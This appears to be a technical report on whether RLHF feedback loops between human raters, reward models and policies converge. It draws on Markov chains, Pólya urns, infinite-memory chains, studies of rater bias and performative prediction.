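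Enlarging the state restores the Markov property, but it doesn't guarantee convergence. If the rater always wanted more of any style she had just seen twice, the loop would stay forever with whichever reply length first appeared twice in a row. The number of states also grows quickly. A rater who reacts to the last 14 replies needs 16,384 states, and one who reacts to a year of weekly replies needs about 4.5 quadrillion. Nobody could estimate that many probabilities from data without further assumptions.

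### Records that only grow

At the extreme, the state can be the loop's entire history. Any process then has the Markov property, because the state already contains all earlier information. But a history that keeps growing has no stationary distribution, for the same reason as the growing store of ratings described earlier. Neither does a state that includes everything a rater has read in her life.

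Pólya's urn, the earlier example of such a store, starts with one vote for long replies and one for short, and each new vote copies an existing vote chosen at random. The first new vote is equally likely to go either way. If it is for long replies, the store holds two long votes and one short, so the next vote is long with probability 2/3. The chance that the first two new votes are both long is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are short is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each.

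The same holds for any number of new votes, n. A particular sequence with k long votes has probability

k! × (n − k)! / (n + 1)!

in whatever order the votes arrive. The number of possible orders is n! / (k! × (n − k)!), and multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1). Every number of long votes from 0 to n is thus equally likely, and so, in the limit, is every share between 0 and 1. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, says that people outside probability theory often need a lengthy explanation of this random limit, and that economists have rediscovered it under the name "lock-in".

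Early votes largely determine the final share of long votes. The first ten new votes account for 83% of the variance in that share, and the first hundred for 98%. If eight of the first ten are long, the final share will be 75% on average, typically give or take 12 points. The urn is still memoryless, because the two current vote counts are enough to predict the next vote.

### Small changes to the copying rule

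In Pólya's urn, a style's chance of getting the next vote is proportional to the number of votes it already has. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) describes urns in which the chance is proportional to a function W(x) of that number, x. If the sum of 1/W(x) over all x is finite, only one style keeps getting votes forever. If W(x) is x to a power between 0 and 1, the shares become equal.

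The penalty formula for the policy roughly indicates which case would apply to RLHF. Suppose the reward model is fitted to the votes, so that the score gap is the logarithm of the ratio of long votes to short ones, and the starting policy writes both styles equally often. The ratio of long to short replies under the best policy is then the vote ratio raised to the power 1/λ. If each new voter adopts the style of one reply from this policy, W(x) is x to the power 1/λ. A λ of 1 gives Pólya's urn, a larger λ leads to equal shares, and any smaller λ ends with one style taking all further votes. Anthropic's λ of 0.001 is far into that last range, although real raters don't adopt whatever they read.

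Adding some independent votes makes the share tend to one half. Pemantle describes Friedman's urn, in which each draw adds votes for the chosen style and some for the other. The share always tends to one half, even if each draw adds 1,000 votes for the chosen style and only one for the other. But in that case, the total number of votes would have to grow by a factor of more than 10^150 to halve the average distance from one half.

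In a more realistic loop, one new vote in ten comes from somebody who has never seen the policy's outputs. If 60% of such people prefer long replies, the share tends to 60% in every run. Convergence is still slow, because the store must grow about a thousandfold to halve the average distance from 60%. Developers could speed it up by discarding old votes, which would also keep the state from growing.

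The state may not need much room to account for a rater's whole past. Suppose her taste follows a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards the style of each new reply. That single number reflects every reply she has read, but the weight of each falls by 10% a round. If it captures everything about her past that affects her next rating, the state can include it instead of her full history. Nobody has established that such a summary exists for real raters.

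### Memory without end

A loop can also settle without being memoryless at all. Mathematicians study processes in which the next output depends on the whole infinite past, under the name of chains with complete connections or chains of infinite order. Let g(a | x₁, x₂, …) be the probability that the next output is a, where x₁ is the last output, x₂ the one before it, and so on. Dias and Friedli (2013), in *Uniqueness vs. non-uniqueness in complete connections with modified majority rules*, define the influence of everything more than j rounds back as

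varⱼ = the largest possible |g(a | x) − g(a | y)|, for pasts x and y that agree on the last j outputs

Assume that there are finitely many possible outputs, that each always has at least some minimum probability, and that varⱼ shrinks to zero as j grows. At least one stationary process then exists, meaning a way for the loop to run forever with unchanging probabilities. Wolfgang Doeblin and Robert Fortet showed in 1937 that there is exactly one if

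Σ varⱼ < ∞

Anders Johansson and Anders Öberg later proved that a weaker condition is enough:

Σ varⱼ² < ∞

Both formulas sum over all j. The conditions require the influence of the distant past to fade fast enough, but it need not ever reach zero.

For example, a rater might choose by a formula like Bradley and Terry's, with a score gap between long and short replies that is a weighted sum over all past outputs. Each long output adds its weight and each short one subtracts it. Gallesco, Gallo and Takahashi (2014) cover this case in *Characterization of the stability of chains associated with g-measures* and show that varⱼ is roughly proportional to the total weight of all outputs more than j rounds back.

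| Weight of an output n rounds back | Tenth-last output compared with the last | Σ varⱼ | Σ varⱼ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every round | 1/512 | finite | finite |
| Proportional to 1/n^2.5 | 1/316 | finite | finite |
| Proportional to 1/n^1.75 | 1/56 | infinite | finite |
| Proportional to 1/n^1.25 | 1/18 | infinite | infinite |

In the first three rows, the loop has a unique stationary process, and Gallesco and colleagues also prove that it approaches this process in total variation distance from every possible past. In the last row, some pairs of pasts leave a difference that never disappears. There may still be only one stationary process, in which case the difference can be detected only in events that involve infinitely many rounds, which no developer will ever observe.

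The exponent of 2 in Johansson and Öberg's condition can't be raised. For every exponent above 2, Berger, Hoffman and Sidoravicius (2003), in *Nonuniqueness for specifications in ℓ²⁺ᵋ*, constructed a rule that meets the condition with that exponent but has several stationary processes. *Doeblin measures* (2023) comes closer to the boundary by proving that the process is unique if the variation of log g eventually stays below c/√n for some constant c < 2. If there are infinitely many possible outputs, a stationary process may not exist at all, as Johansson, Öberg and Pollicott point out in *Countable state shifts and uniqueness of g-measures*.

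In *Chains with complete connections*, Fernández and Maillard give a condition that doesn't depend on how fast the influence of past rounds fades. For each past round, they take the largest effect that changing only that round's output could have on the next round's probabilities. If these effects add up to less than 1, there is at most one stationary process.

Suppose a rater tosses a coin to choose a style in 40% of rounds, and in the other 60% copies a past output, picked with any fixed set of weights on how far back it lies. The effects add up to 0.6, so the condition holds even if she often copies very old outputs. If we trace a choice back through the outputs it copied, each step has a 40% chance of reaching a coin toss. The trail therefore ends after 2.5 choices on average, and nothing before that toss affects the current choice. In Pólya's urn there are no coin tosses, so every trail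 ends at one of the two original votes.

### When the distant past keeps its influence

In 1993, Maury Bramson and Steven Kalikow found the first rule of this kind with more than one stationary process. Applied to raters, the rule is that each round the rater randomly chooses how many rounds to look back. She then picks the style that was more common over that stretch with probability 1 − ε, and the other with probability ε.

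Bramson and Kalikow proved that suitable lengths exist, and Gallesco, Gallo and Takahashi (2013) calculated specific ones in *Explicit estimates in the Bramson-Kalikow model*. In one example, where ε is 25%, the rater looks at the last 217 rounds with probability 1/3 and at the last 577 to the power of 217 rounds with probability 2/9. The remaining stretches are longer still. With these lengths, the same rule allows one loop that leans towards long replies forever and another that leans towards short ones.

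Each style has at least a 25% chance in every round, so the probability distributions for the next output after any two histories overlap by at least half. In a Markov chain whose state was only the last output, that overlap would force convergence. Here the state is the whole history, so two loops that produce the same next output still have different pasts. A slight lean toward one style survives because random fluctuations largely cancel over a very long stretch, so the majority almost always reflects the lean. The rater then follows that majority with 75% probability, however narrow it is.

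No real loop could work this way, because 577 to the power of 217 has about 600 digits. Gallesco and colleagues also give an example in which the lengths grow much more slowly, but even there the second length is about 4.3 billion rounds. Bramson and Kalikow's result limits what mathematicians can prove about infinite memory, but it is very weak evidence that annotators and reward models would lock in for this reason.

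The sudden switch from one majority to the other also matters. Dias and Friedli studied models adapted from Berger, Hoffman and Sidoravicius and showed that if a narrow majority has only a proportionally small effect, the stationary process is unique however slowly the influence of the past fades. The response to the majority can be very steep, as long as it has no jump at the midpoint. The policy's response to a score gap is smooth in this sense, even when the penalty is weak. However, uniqueness does not guarantee fast convergence, and over the number of rounds that developers run, a very steep response may be impossible to tell from a jump.

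### Changing rules that look like memory

The past can also persist because the rule changes, without any memory beyond the present state. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, give a clear example. They start from Griffiths and Kalish's chain of learners, which settles at the prior when everyone sees the same amount of data, and instead let the amount grow slowly, so that learner t sees

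mₜ = (4/d²) × ln(n × t / (ε × p))

examples. Here n is the number of hypotheses, p is the prior probability of the first one, and ε is the acceptable chance of having lost it at any given round. The number d measures how different its data are from those of its closest rival. If the two give probabilities aᵢ and bᵢ to each possible example i, then d² = 1 − (Σ √(aᵢ × bᵢ))².

In the earlier chain with two hypotheses about reply length, d² is 0.64. Suppose the chain starts at B, the hypothesis that long replies are better, which has a prior of 0.2. For every later learner to have at least a 95% chance of holding B, the first needs to see 34 choices, the hundredth 62 and the thousandth 77. If every learner saw 34, the chance of B would eventually fall to 20%.

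Every learner in this chain still responds only to her immediate predecessor, so the chain is memoryless, but it violates the premise that the update rule is the same in every round. Chazelle and Wang see the result as a way to keep a language or a social norm alive. Growing batches of ratings might likewise help a developer preserve the raters' original preferences, but they would preserve an accident in the first batch just as well.

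Whether a process appears to have memory or a changing rule depends partly on how its state is defined. In Pólya's urn, each new vote moves the share less than the one before, so the rule changes from round to round if the state is only the share. Defining the state as both vote counts makes the rule fixed, but then the state never recurs.

Similar choices arise when developers replace base models, guidelines or annotators. If they switch among a fixed list of versions with the same probabilities each round, adding the current version to the state makes the rule fixed again, and the loop may well converge. If they never return to a base model after replacing it, adding the date to the state would make the rule formally fixed, but dates don't recur either. Developers could then show at most that the effect of the starting preferences fades.

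New annotators change the rule if they differ from the old ones, but they also remove memory. Chazelle and Wang describe an experiment in which each person looked at a cloud of 20 dots and redrew it from memory for the next person. The dots were first scattered around a falling line, but after nine steps they followed a rising one. They remark that the experiment fails if one person does every step, because using different learners prevents long-term memory. Frequent turnover among annotators would make a loop depend less on old outputs, except through any old ratings that stay in the training data.

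### How to test for memory

A developer can check whether the recorded state is complete by fitting two models to predict the next round's ratings, one from the current state alone and one from the current and previous states. If the second model predicts clearly better on data that neither was fitted to, the recorded state is incomplete.

For the rater who tires of repetition, the test would compare her next choice after two long replies with her choice after a short reply and then a long one. Her true chance of choosing a long reply is 25% in the first case and 50% in the second. With about 60 observations of each case, the developer would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Collecting that many from one rater would take about 300 rounds, so in practice the developer would have to test many raters.

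But pooling raters who differ from one another makes them appear to have memory when they don't. Suppose half of them choose long replies 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, and these rates never change. After a long choice, the chance of another is 89% if the choice before it was also long and 50% if it was short. The earlier choice helps predict the next one only because it indicates which kind of rater is choosing. Including each rater's identity in the state solves this, provided each has rated enough replies to show her usual preference.

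Measurement error has a similar effect. In the two-state loop where raters' taste switches from short to long with probability 0.1 and back with probability 0.3, suppose each reading of that taste is wrong 20% of the time. After a reading of "short", the chance that the next one is also "short" is 73% if the previous reading was "short" and 68% if it was "long". The loop is memoryless, but one noisy reading doesn't fully identify its state, so an older reading still adds information. Developers could reduce this error by asking more questions per round.

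A negative result also has limits, because the round before last may have no noticeable effect even if hundreds of earlier outputs, each with a tiny effect, together have a considerable one. It would make sense to repeat the test with a running average of everything the rater has seen.

Random assignment gives a cleaner test of whether exposure has a lasting effect on raters. In the first round, a randomly chosen half of the raters would see mostly long replies and the other half mostly short ones. In the second round, all raters would see the same replies, and the developer would then compare the two groups' ratings in the third. A difference between the groups would mean that a state consisting only of the reward model and the policy is incomplete. If the difference disappeared when the developer compared raters with the same measured taste after the second round, adding the raters' present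 taste to the state would be enough.

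## How human raters carry their past into their ratings

The effect of a rater's past on her ratings violates a premise of the Markov-chain argument only if it makes the recorded state incomplete or changes the rule from round to round. Whether it does either often depends on how long the effect lasts. The argument already allows for careless or random answers.

### The previous item

Annotators' judgements depend partly on the item they saw just before. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) looked for correlations between successive judgements in three crowdsourced datasets. They found that after giving one item a label, an annotator could be more or less likely to give the next item the same label, and that a poor item could raise or lower the next item's score. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues also found that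 judgements changed with the order of the items.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports one annotator's experience of the effect. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt more sensitive to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they might have received after more objective ones. This is one person's impression, but it fits the correlations. Question order also matters. According to *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators in an earlier experiment labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came before one about offensive language, and 39.3% when it came after.

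Contrast effects can be strong within a session and still leave the loop memoryless from one round to the next. The current policy wrote every reply in the current batch, and the state includes that policy, so the state already determines how likely a rater is to see each sequence of replies. A contrast effect that fades before the next batch therefore adds no information from earlier rounds. If developers retrained continuously while people were still rating, they would have to add the last few items to the state.

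Mathur and colleagues point out that all workers usually see the items in the same order, so the effect of the previous item doesn't cancel out when developers combine their scores. Suppose 60% of raters choose a certain reply if they have just read a poor one, and 50% if they have just read a good one. If each rater gets a separate random order, about 55% choose it overall. If they all get the same order, the figure is either 60% or 50%, and adding raters won't bring it closer to 55%.

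If developers reshuffle the shared order for every batch, the result is still random noise, but there is more of it. If they always show certain kinds of reply first, the result is a constant bias. This bias changes where the loop settles but doesn't violate any premise, because the ordering rule is the same in every round.

### Tired raters and practised ones

*Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) distinguishes slips, which people make despite knowing the right answer, from mistakes, which they make because they don't know it. It hypothesizes that slips become more common towards the end of an annotation schedule and mistakes become rarer. If so, average accuracy could stay flat while annotators were both tiring and learning.

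Fatigue usually wears off before the next batch. If raters spend the same share of every round tired, fatigue makes their ratings less reliable but doesn't carry over from one round to the next. The effects of practice last longer. An annotator may judge the same pair of replies differently in her fifth week than in her first, and a model of the feedback loop can't predict the difference if its state leaves out her experience.

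Developers can fix this by recording how many comparisons each annotator has made. That number only grows, so a state that includes it never recurs. But if practice stops making a difference after, say, 5,000 comparisons, developers can count everyone beyond that point as "experienced", which keeps the number of possible states finite and allows them to recur.

Habituation is harder to record. An annotator who has read thousands of replies that open with praise may stop noticing the praise, while another who has made the same number of comparisons may have read few such replies. The state would need to include a summary of what each annotator has read, such as the running average described earlier. Differences between early and late items in one task don't show whether annotators habituate over a whole contract, because fatigue could produce the same pattern.

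### Preferences made on the spot

Some raters may have no preference to carry from one round to the next. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies decades of survey research to RLHF. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He called these non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but give one when asked. Psychologists later found that people also construct preferences as they answer, from whatever considerations come to mind. Such a preference may be sincere and still change with the context.

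Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases where an annotator had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

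They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They distinguished the two mainly by content. For example, a large difference on a greeting counted as a non-attitude because people have little to prefer in a greeting. Their finding that content strongly predicts the category is therefore partly circular.

The 44 cases also don't show how often annotators contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. For pairs of similar prompts in PRISM, the paper's main count is 136 inconsistent pairs of 683 (20%). The count in an appendix is 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold.

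Rewording a prompt sometimes changed its ratings substantially in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. The ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator rated a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and one pair is debatable because it matches a question about finding weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them" with a penetration-testing student's request for detailed steps.

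A loop can more easily be memoryless if raters construct their preferences while answering. If a rater's answer depends only on the replies, the wording of the question and chance, then nothing she read in earlier rounds can affect it, and her inconsistency is only noise. Earlier rounds do matter if recent outputs affect what comes to mind as she rates. For example, a rater who has spent the morning reading confident answers may judge the next one mainly on its confidence.

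A feedback loop with such raters could still converge, but that would show only that the distribution of their answers was stable, not that any rater had stable preferences.

The earlier check with repeated reply pairs can separate noise from lasting change if developers vary the interval between repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, which they estimate would add 5–10% to the cost. If annotators reverse 20% of their choices both on the same day and after a month, the reversals are probably noise. If the rate rises to 30% after a month, something has changed in between.

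### The 18.6% of prompts whose label flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Their measure of inconsistency here has nothing to do with repeated ratings. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 harm themes and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme in which she had rated at least five prompts, they then calculated

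inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

where the random sets contained as many ratings as the theme did. A value near 0 means that she rated all prompts in the theme much alike. A value near 1 means that her ratings varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

The researchers split the annotators at the median, so the filter removed half of them. They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with draws from all annotators, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The researchers don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. The numbers would roughly match if the dataset had 150 prompts and they added both counts. In that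 case, removing the less consistent half flipped only about 11% of the labels.

A high score on this measure doesn't necessarily mean unreliable judgement. An annotator who rates every prompt about weapons at 90 and every prompt about privacy at 20 has an inconsistency of 0. Another who rates the mild prompts in both themes at 20 and the serious ones at 90 has an inconsistency of about 1, even if she would give the same ratings when asked again.

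The more consistent half of the raters also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to judge more permissively. Another possible explanation is that people who treat a whole topic as dangerous give higher and more uniform ratings.

Either way, the result shows that the labels depend on who is rating, but not that annotators' pasts affect their ratings. The rule therefore stays constant only if the mix of annotators does. The mix of topics may matter even more, since themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as annotators did in a statistical model of the inconsistency scores. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet tested whether filtering annotators this way improves a reward model.

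### Training raters and rewording the question

Developers also deliberately change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could make people's choices fit the formula a learning algorithm assumes. Participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. The researchers taught these values to everyone, so they were trying to change how participants expressed their preferences, not what participants valued.

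The partial return formula adds up the points collected along the path, while the regret formula measures how far the vehicle's decisions fall short of the best ones available. A path that collects a coin but heads away from the goal can rank higher than another path by partial return but lower by regret.

Showing participants the partial return or the regret of each path moved their choices towards the corresponding formula (p < 0.01, with about 40 people per group). Training people to calculate either measure also moved their choices towards the one they had learned, with ten people per group. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return (p < 0.05), but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect in groups of nine.

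Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained people on the delivery task and then had them judge a space-themed game with different rewards. Training in partial return still affected their choices in the new game, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and people trained in it reported more trouble concentrating. The untrained group's choices were also close to regret already, which left less room for change.

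These groups were small, and a game with known points is far simpler than judging prose. Still, the results show that labels can change while the underlying values stay the same. If developers reword the question between rounds, they change the rule. When training carries over to a new task, the state must include each rater's past training, which developers can easily add because they provide it.

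Developers may rewrite guidelines because of faults they noticed in the last model. The developers are then part of the loop, and the state must include the guidelines. The loop can still be memoryless if revisions depend only on the current model and guidelines, but a developer whose revisions are also influenced by the memory of a scandal from two years ago would break that condition.

### Beliefs about the system

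Raters may also base their rating of a reply on how they expect the system to use that rating. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who thought they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their judgement to teach it a norm.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied beliefs about a system's abilities. One group of participants first watched a simulated self-driving car drive well and overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Participants then watched 15 pairs of videos of the car. Each pair showed two legal ways of driving, a faster one that could end badly if the car made an error and a slower, more cautious one.

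People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015; effect size, Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there were no ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would have a stronger preference for caution than one from the safe-driving group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

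The result needs some caution because of how the researchers selected the data. They recruited 259 people, kept 146 after attention checks, and analysed 46 per group, using only answers given with extreme confidence. The attention checks and confidence ratings came after the videos, so the videos may have affected which answers the researchers counted as well as the answers themselves.

If raters' past experience affects their ratings and the effect lasts between rounds, the usual description of the loop's state is incomplete because it leaves that experience out. A rater who saw the model give dangerous medical advice three rounds ago may still favour its cautious replies, even though the current version no longer makes that error. Two loops with the same reward model, policy and rater values could then produce different ratings because their raters had seen different failures.

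Adding the raters' beliefs to the state would solve this, and a short questionnaire could measure them. Another remedy is to show labellers the newest policy's behaviour at intervals while collecting ratings, which Dandekar and colleagues suggest as a way to keep beliefs accurate. This would also bring the process closer to being memoryless, because beliefs would then depend mainly on the current policy, which is already in the state.

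### When raters' bad days average out

Influences inside the rater, such as stress or distress, are the hardest to record. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a framework for auditing them. It uses "rater state" to mean a person's current emotions, attention and self-regulation. This report uses "condition" instead, to avoid confusion with the state of the loop.

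Let p₀ be the probability that raters prefer reply a to reply b in their normal condition, f the share of labels that they give in an altered condition, and δ the change in probability that the condition causes. The share of all labels that favour a is then on average

p₀ + f × δ

The changes average out as the number of labels grows if they are independent across raters and over time and centred on zero, but not if they mostly go in one direction. Suppose raters are under strain for 20% of the labels, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more comforting of two replies. An even split then becomes 53–47, however many labels the developer collects. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the best policy turned this same small lead into about 77–23.

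This shift survives even if the raters are independent of one another. Correlation between them doesn't change the average shift, but it again makes a large group count for no more than a much smaller one. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 that share conditions, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Each gives one label. Dividing 1,000 by

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1 = 20.9

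gives the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. If opinion is evenly split, the typical error in the measured share rises from 1.6 points to 7.2.

A shift that survives averaging doesn't necessarily break a premise of the Markov-chain argument. That depends on how the strain changes between rounds.

| Pattern of strain | Effect on ratings | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad days, independent for each rater | Averages out over many labels | None |
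| Good and bad weeks that all raters share, independent of earlier weeks | Averages out only over many rounds | None |
| The same level of strain in every round | A constant shift | None |
| Strain that builds up as raters read disturbing material | A shift that depends on their past reading | Complete state, unless it records the strain or its causes |
| Less strain after a vendor improves its support for staff | A shift that changes on that date | Constant rule |

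Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters who have seen more distressing content will favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They have not tested this, and say that doing so would require companies' own data on individual raters. Their values for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative.

They plan a pilot to compare three training stages of an open language model on 200 prompts. It would test whether their measures of emotional style are reliable, but not whether raters' conditions caused any differences. Their evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who compare replies.

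### Whether new raters help the loop forget

Annotator turnover could weaken all of these effects, because newcomers haven't read the loop's earlier outputs, seen the model's old failures or grown tired of its style. If a quarter of the annotators leave at random after each round, fewer than 2% of the original group remain after 14 rounds.

The influence of annotators who leave can survive in the policy as well as in their old ratings, because the policy learned from them and newcomers read what it writes. Suppose the policy writes only long replies, and in each round a tenth of the remaining annotators who don't yet prefer long replies come to prefer them. The share of all annotators who prefer long replies then settles at a level that depends on how many newcomers join and what they already like.

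| Annotators replaced each round | Final share if 40% of newcomers prefer long replies | Final share if 70% of newcomers do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 68% | 84% |
| 25% | 54% | 77% |
| 50% | 45% | 73% |

If 40% of newcomers prefer long replies, replacing more than a third of the annotators each round eventually leaves fewer than half of all annotators with that preference. A reward model trained on new ratings would then favour short replies, so turnover could undo the lock-in on long ones. Turnover at any rate would fail to undo it if 70% of newcomers already preferred long replies.

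New annotators who have used similar chatbots for years could easily have such a preference. They may also bring beliefs about what these systems can do. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people may judge an agent partly by their past experience with similar ones. New annotators in 2026 are therefore a weaker source of outside preferences than they would have been before chatbots became common.

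New raters' preferences may keep changing as more people use AI systems. If each year's new raters like long replies more than the last year's did, the rule governing the feedback loop changes over time, even if no rater stays long enough to change. If new raters' preferences shift because they have used the developer's own product, the public is part of the loop, and a complete description of the loop's state would have to include the public.

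Rater turnover would also matter less if an AI system did more of the rating. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias could then pass from one model to the next without any human rater.

A developer could measure new raters' chatbot use and preferences by asking which chatbots they use and having them judge a fixed set of reply pairs before they read any of the model's outputs. If those first judgements stay the same from one group of new raters to the next, turnover is pulling the loop towards stable preferences formed outside it. If they move steadily towards the style of current chatbots, hiring new raters will not bring back the preferences people had before.

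## When repeated retraining reaches a fixed point

A developer could also ask only how the next batch of ratings as a whole depends on the model in use, without tracking raters' histories. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) take this approach to any predictive model that changes what it predicts, and they call such predictions performative. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge her more interest, which makes her more likely to default.

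Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that people produce when the developer deploys a model with parameters θ. For a reward model, the data are comparisons between replies, and θ can affect both the replies and the raters' tastes. Each round of retraining fits a new model to the data that the old one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a data point. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining on that data returns the same model, so a stable model is a fixed point of the loop.

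This setup assumes strict memorylessness, meaning that the distribution of data depends only on which model is deployed. Deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution, so the raters' current tastes can't affect the data separately.

### A loop with one number

Suppose one number describes how formal raters like replies to be, with 0 for neutral and negative numbers for informal. The raters' average preference is 1 before any model influences them, and afterwards it is

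average preference = 1 + e × (the model's last value)

where the model's value is the average preference that it learned from the previous round, and e is how strongly raters follow the model. If e is 0.5, the model's value goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2. A model at 2 produces an average preference of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so it fits its own data exactly. The loop converges, but raters end up liking replies twice as formal as they did at the start.

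If e is 1.2, the model's value goes from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64, reaches about 26 after ten rounds and 187 after twenty, and never stops growing. A stable model also exists here, at −5, because 1 + 1.2 × (−5) = −5. But a loop that starts anywhere else moves away from it, so retraining won't necessarily reach a stable model just because one exists.

### The condition for convergence

The general theorem of Perdomo and colleagues uses three numbers:

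- The data sensitivity, e, limits how much the data respond to the model. If two models are a certain distance apart, their data are at most e times that distance apart. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other.
- The strong convexity, g, is the least that the loss curves upwards as the model changes. The larger g is, the more firmly the data determine the best model.
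- The smoothness, b, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change. The larger b is, the further a small change in the data can move the best model.

Retraining converges if

e < g / b

because each round then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most e × b / g, which is less than 1. Such an update is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and the loop approaches it from every start. In the example with one number, fitting the average means minimising the squared error, for which g and b are both 2, so the condition is that e is less than 1.

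Two loops that retrain on the same data get the same model, whatever models they had before. Their models can stay different only if they produce different data, and the condition ensures that this difference shrinks. Like Nazarov and colleagues' condition, it doesn't require the distributions to overlap.

The theorem also bounds the number of rounds needed to get close to the stable value. With e at 0.5 and a model that starts at 0, the theorem guarantees a value within 0.01 of the stable one after 11 rounds, though the loop needs only 8. Convergence is much slower near the threshold. With e at 0.95, the stable value is 20, and a loop that starts at 0 is only about halfway there after 14 rounds, the number of batches Meta collected for Llama 2.

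Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may not converge if any one of the three assumptions fails. The need for strong convexity is the least obvious. Suppose the loss is y × θ, which is not strongly convex, the model θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and raters respond with y = e × θ, where e is positive. If θ starts slightly above 0, y is positive and the best fit is −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small e is.

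Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that the logarithmic loss, which developers use to fit a reward model's Bradley–Terry scores, is not strongly convex without a penalty on large parameters. But the theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so a loop that doesn't meet it may still settle.

### A stable model need not be the best one

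A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. Retraining doesn't optimize for this, because it evaluates every candidate on the data the previous model produced.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their example can be adapted to raters. Suppose half the prompts are technical and half are casual. On technical prompts, the model predicts that raters will choose the long reply with probability 0.5 + θ, and they actually choose it with probability 0.7 + 0.2 × θ. On casual prompts, the same probabilities apply to the short reply.

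| Model | θ | Predicted share | Actual share | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the raters' preference. Raters move towards the exaggerated preference, which makes their choices slightly more predictable, and this gain outweighs the error the exaggeration adds to the model's predictions. If the loss is strongly convex, the two models are at most 2 × L × e / g apart, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The models are therefore close when raters respond weakly.

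When raters respond strongly to the model, a stable model can have the highest possible loss on its own data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that this can happen even when the model's predictions match the average outcome in every group of cases. For example, if raters simply copy the model, the share who choose the long reply always equals the share it predicted, so every prediction is stable. The squared error is greatest when the raters split evenly and zero when they are unanimous.

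The performatively optimal model for these raters is therefore one that makes them all agree, whatever they wanted before. Stability and optimality both concern how well a model predicts raters, so a developer can't use either to judge whether the change in preferences was good for the raters.

### People who respond gradually

Raters are unlikely to adjust fully to a new model in one round. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown et al., 2020) lets the next distribution of data depend on both the deployed model and the previous distribution, so the state includes people's current behaviour as well as the model. At a fixed point, the model is the best fit to the data, and the data stay the same as long as the model does. The paper extends the earlier convergence theorems to this setting.

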